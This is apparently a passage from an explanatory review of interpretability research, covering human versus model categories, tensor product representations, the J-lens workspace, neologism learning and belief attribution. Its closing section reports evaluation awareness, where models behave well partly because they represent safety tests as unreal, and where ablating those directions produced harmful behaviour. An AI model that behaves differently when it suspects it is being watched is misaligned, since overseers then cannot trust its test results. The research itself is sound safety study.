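| Typical failure | The vector tracks a correlated property, or detects a concept but steers it badly | The circuit omits backup or opposing parts, or another circuit passes the same tests | The label is too broad or narrow, or the text contains confabulated details |
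| Cost | Two averages for a difference of means; training on up to billions of activations for a dictionary | A trained replacement model for attribution graphs, then hours of skilled work on each | One or more model calls for a label; for a verbalizer, 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips for a model with 27 billion parameters, then about 500 tokens per activation |

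## Whether human categories match what models learn

A label such as "rabbit" or "France" suggests that a model sorts the world roughly as people do. This idea combines four claims, and researchers sometimes offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | What it would mean for the category "bird" |
|---|---|
| Researchers can read human categories from a model | A probe separates birds from other animals |
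| The model uses these categories | Replacing "bird" with "fish" inside the model changes its answer to whether the animal has feathers |
| The model draws boundaries where people do | It counts penguins as birds and bats as something else, and treats robins as better examples than penguins |
| Words cover everything the model represents | Every other category it uses for animals also has a name or a description |

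### Agreement between models

Researchers can use probes to read many human categories from models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that capable models are bound to learn similar representations because they all model the same world. If so, networks should represent things more and more alike as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text.

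Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models by comparing nearest neighbours. If one model places "wolf", "cat" and "puppy" closest to "dog", and another places "wolf", "cat" and "bone" closest, two of the three neighbours match, so the score for "dog" is 0.67. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest average score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

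Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common similarity scores rise with network size, regardless of what the networks have learned. After they corrected for this, the similarity between models in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the similarity in nearest neighbours remained. Even complete similarity would not show that models share people's categories, because models trained on similar data could also share categories that nobody has named.

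In 2025, Park and colleagues extended their work on word pairs to hierarchies such as mammals within animals, looking for a pattern that people would recognise. If the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), the difference between them, (0, 1), is at right angles to the vector for "animal". Moving from "animal" to "mammal" then adds information without making the thing any more or less an animal. In the last layer of real models, they found that the corresponding angles were close to right angles.

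Lee and colleagues explain why a comparison with random vectors adds little support. If a random vector r replaces "animal", the dot product to check is

(mammal − r) · r = mammal · r − r · r

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the first term is close to zero, so the result is about −‖r‖², which can't be zero. The random vector therefore fails the test whatever the model has learned. Invented categories are a fairer comparison, and they produced the same geometry as real ones. These right angles are therefore poor evidence that models represent hierarchies, though models may well do so.

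### Who did what to whom

People also use categories for the parts of a sentence, such as subject and object. If an activation were just a sum of word vectors, it would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", even though the subject and object are swapped. Cognitive scientists call this difficulty the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve it with tensor product representations, which Smolensky proposed in 1990.

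Such a representation pairs each *filler*, such as "cats", with a *role*, such as "subject". Each has its own vector, and the tensor product multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other to give a grid of numbers. If "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), leaving out the verb gives these grids:

| | Cats chase dogs: subject | Cats chase dogs: object | Dogs chase cats: subject | Dogs chase cats: object |
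|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the grids for all the pairs and applying a linear map, W, and a constant, b, gives the final vector:

W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + …) + b

McCoy and colleagues fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that this formula matched a network's activations as closely as possible. They then replaced the activations with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. The network's behaviour changed little or not at all, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. They studied one of the language models, GPT-OSS-20b, more closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

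They also used the formula to work out how to edit an activation. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The network then behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

A network could instead store a separate direction for every pair, such as "cats as subject". For 1,000 nouns and ten roles, that would take 10,000 directions, compared with 1,010 filler and role vectors. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject, and it still worked on sentences that did. If the network had stored a separate direction for "scientist as subject", the formula could not have predicted it.

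The edit is good evidence that the model uses something like grammatical roles. However, the researchers supplied the list of fillers and roles, and a different list might fit too. A close fit also doesn't show that the model's "subject" covers exactly the words a linguist would call subjects.

### Robins, penguins and the edges of categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit categories such as "bird" or "furniture". The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took vectors for the same items from more than 40 openly available models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

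To compare category boundaries, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as people had used. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The vectors that models assign to words before any processing scored about 0.45 on average, and vectors from each model's best layer scored about 0.55. All the models did much better than chance, but none reproduced people's groups.

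Size mattered less than the type of model. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads a whole text at once, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are even older and assign each word one fixed vector, came close to the best scores of modern models. Much of the agreement may therefore come from which words often occur together in text.

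The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, then compared the model's ranking with people's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. If people rank robin, sparrow, owl, penguin and a model ranks sparrow, penguin, robin, owl, the correlation is 0. BERT reached 0.38, but most models were below 0.2. The initial word vectors preserved typicality better than the layers that separated categories best.

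A model may have information about typicality even if the correlation here is low, because the cosine is only one way to read that information, and a probe or a direct question might reveal more. The researchers could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information aggressively while people keep richer categories. They based this on a score to which two things contribute:

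score = bits of information that the group gives about the item + average squared distance from the centre of the group

Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit, because knowing an item's group narrows eight possibilities to four. A lower total counts as more efficient, and the models' groups always had lower totals than people's. The k-means algorithm is designed to reduce distances within groups, so it has an advantage over categories that people made for other purposes.

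A model may also draw a different distinction from the one a person would. OthelloGPT separates "mine" from "yours", while a person watching the game would naturally separate black from white. Both pairs of words are ordinary English, so researchers can describe the model's distinction without new vocabulary once they find the right words.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a better place to look for categories that people lack, because it plays better than any human. Earlier studies found human concepts such as king safety in chess programs. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have but could learn.

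Researchers searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguish the line of play it prefers from worse alternatives. They discarded directions that games between people already explained, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Then they gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining directions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe the teaching as successful and report that all four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind.

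The study had only four players, so it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to the puzzles. But it suggests that people can learn a concept that has no name, since the grandmasters learned from examples without a definition in words. The study is limited in what it can show about coverage, because the researchers had removed any concepts that were too hard to teach.

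### What a model is ready to say

Language models produce words themselves, so the question of coverage also applies to what they can say about their own activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of an activation a model can put into words. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech and reasoning, while most processing happens outside this workspace.

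They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would change the activations in the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the final matrix U converts the result into a score for every token:

scores = U · J · h

(This leaves out a normalisation step.) The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged, and it works less well in early layers. The averaging picks out words that the activation could lead the model to say in many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one.

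Each token therefore has its own direction in the activation. The researchers define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few of these directions, usually up to 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations at every layer they measured.

This small part has a large effect on reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 questions.

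To check whether other directions would work as well, the researchers represented each unspoken concept with a difference of averages instead of the J-lens, then split that vector in two.

| What the researchers swapped | New answer as expected |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it, with most of the variation | 28% |
| The part outside it, while holding the J-space part fixed | 6% |

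The last row suggests that the outside part mostly worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time but had little effect on the continuations.

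The separation was even clearer for line breaks. When the model was only continuing a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at every position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero in the strongest version of the test. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging the sentiment of a text. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

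The figure of less than 10% covers only "verbalizable" representations, meaning those for which the model is ready to output a word. People can also describe representations outside that share. For example, the character count is outside the J-space during ordinary writing, but "the number of characters in the line" describes it well. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at dictionary features outside the J-space, they found mostly low-level matters such as grammar and bookkeeping, much of which linguists have words for.

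The figure also depends on the method. The J-lens has directions only for single-token concepts, so it can miss longer names and phrases. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles these numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a way the J-lens misses.

### An argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI. Their argument has four premises:

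1. People and models have different concepts.
2. To understand or control a model, people have to refer to its concepts and convey their own to it.
3. Existing words do this badly. Some of the model's concepts have no word, and where a familiar word seems to fit, people assume that the model means the same by it as they do.
4. A new word can refer to a concept at a useful level of detail, and people can combine it with the rest of the language.

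Hewitt and colleagues take the first premise as given and illustrate it with a move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that surprised the best human players. The weak match on typicality also supports the premise, although the agreement on categories shows that the difference is partial. One objection is that the difference will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it should grow again, because models are starting to exceed human abilities in some fields.

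The third premise has good support from research showing that labels are often too broad or too narrow. Hewitt and colleagues would give a unit with such a label a new name, to remind people that its meaning still has to be worked out. Researchers have already coined many words for parts of models, such as "induction head".

To show how neologisms could work, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added a new token to Google's Gemma model. They trained only the vector for this token, using pairs of better and worse answers, so the model processes prompts without the token exactly as it did before.

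For length, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On the test questions, the model never met the requested length when the request used "ensure", but it did so much more often with the new word.

To test diversity, they asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied, which greatly improved its chances.

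Both experiments teach a human concept to a model, so they give no evidence that models have concepts beyond human vocabulary. In a third experiment, the researchers started from the model's own ratings and trained a word for answers that Gemma rates highly. Answers to requests for "extremely" good responses in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scale, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The word worked with "not" even though the training examples never used it that way, but the difference in scores is small.

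### Long descriptions in existing words

One objection to coining new words is that people can express new ideas by combining old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that some description may exist for any concept, but they argue that it could be long and awkward, as if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. They add that descriptions don't combine as easily as the words in "houseboat". On this argument, neologisms are more convenient, but existing language might still be enough in principle.

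In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven styles of answer in Gemma-3-4B, then gave the model a questionnaire about what each word meant. A stronger model condensed the answers into a long description of each word. The researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the new word, and did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each one reproduced.

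| Style of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single words were poor substitutes for new words, but long descriptions did nearly as well. Most of the gap comes from the style that uses "like" often. Without it, the averages are 90% for new words and 92% for descriptions. That style is easy to describe in English, so the description failed because of how the researchers obtained it, not because of a limit of the language.

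A description that works isn't necessarily a good explanation. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, leave sentences unfinished and sound confused. With it, the model gave even more wrong answers than the training examples contained, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the style was simply "wrong".

One of the stranger synonyms was "lack", which Gemma suggested for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. People would not expect this effect from the word's ordinary meaning, so people and models can use the same words without sharing the concepts.

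All seven styles came from instructions that people had written, so existing words were likely to fit them. In a harder test, the researchers trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can state this concept in a sentence, but they could not easily write such an answer themselves.

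### What "believes" and "suspects" add

Psychological words are the hardest to justify. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems through propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as believing, doubting or wanting, toward something that can be true or false. One goal he proposes is "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes over time.

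"The model suspects that this conversation is a test" is a much stronger claim than "a direction for tests is active". It means that the model considers a proposition about this conversation probably true, while an active direction indicates only a topic. The same direction could be active if the user had mentioned a test, or if the model had considered whether this was a test and decided it was not. Pairing fillers with roles might help to represent the proposition, but it would not show whether the model believes it.

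For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about a subject, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and words such as "orange" appeared in the J-lens. These words appeared less often when the models were told to ignore the subject, but still more often than with no instruction, when they almost never appeared. So someone who sees "orange" in the J-lens can't tell whether the model is following an instruction to think about citrus fruits or failing to follow one to ignore them.

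*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions for calling a representation a belief. The representation should be accurate on matters where the model can be expected to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of representation works across different subjects. Finally, the model should use the representation when it acts. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

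Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a practical test of these ideas. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could behave differently in real use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of tests in descriptions of activations, they had no correct answers to compare with, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they predicted how this measure should change under three manipulations:

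- Conversations from tests should produce more mentions than conversations from real use.
- Rewriting a test to make it more realistic should reduce the mentions.
- Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing should raise or lower them.

All three predictions held, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something in the model, since confabulated mentions of tests would be unlikely to rise and fall in this way. But a representation of "this text looks artificial" would also respond to the difference between tests and real use, and to more realistic wording. That explanation fits the steering result less well, because the researchers used a direction for testing itself. Still, steering may have made the idea of testing more active without changing what the model took to be true.

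| Condition for belief | What it requires here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is stronger in real tests | Descriptions mention tests more often there |
| Coherence | It is weaker when the model represents the conversation as real use | None of the three manipulations checks this |
| Uniformity | The model represents its other beliefs in the same way | None of the three manipulations checks this |
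| Use | The model acts on it | Some, from experiments with the J-lens |

Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens output during some safety tests. Ablating the directions for these words could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. The model's good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on representing the situation as unreal. But "unreal" is broader than "a test", because a model might also treat a scenario as a story it has been asked to continue.

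The evidence supports saying that a model represents signs of a test and that such representations can affect what it does. To justify saying that the model "suspects" a test, researchers would also have to show that the representation coheres with the model's other representations and works the same way for other propositions.
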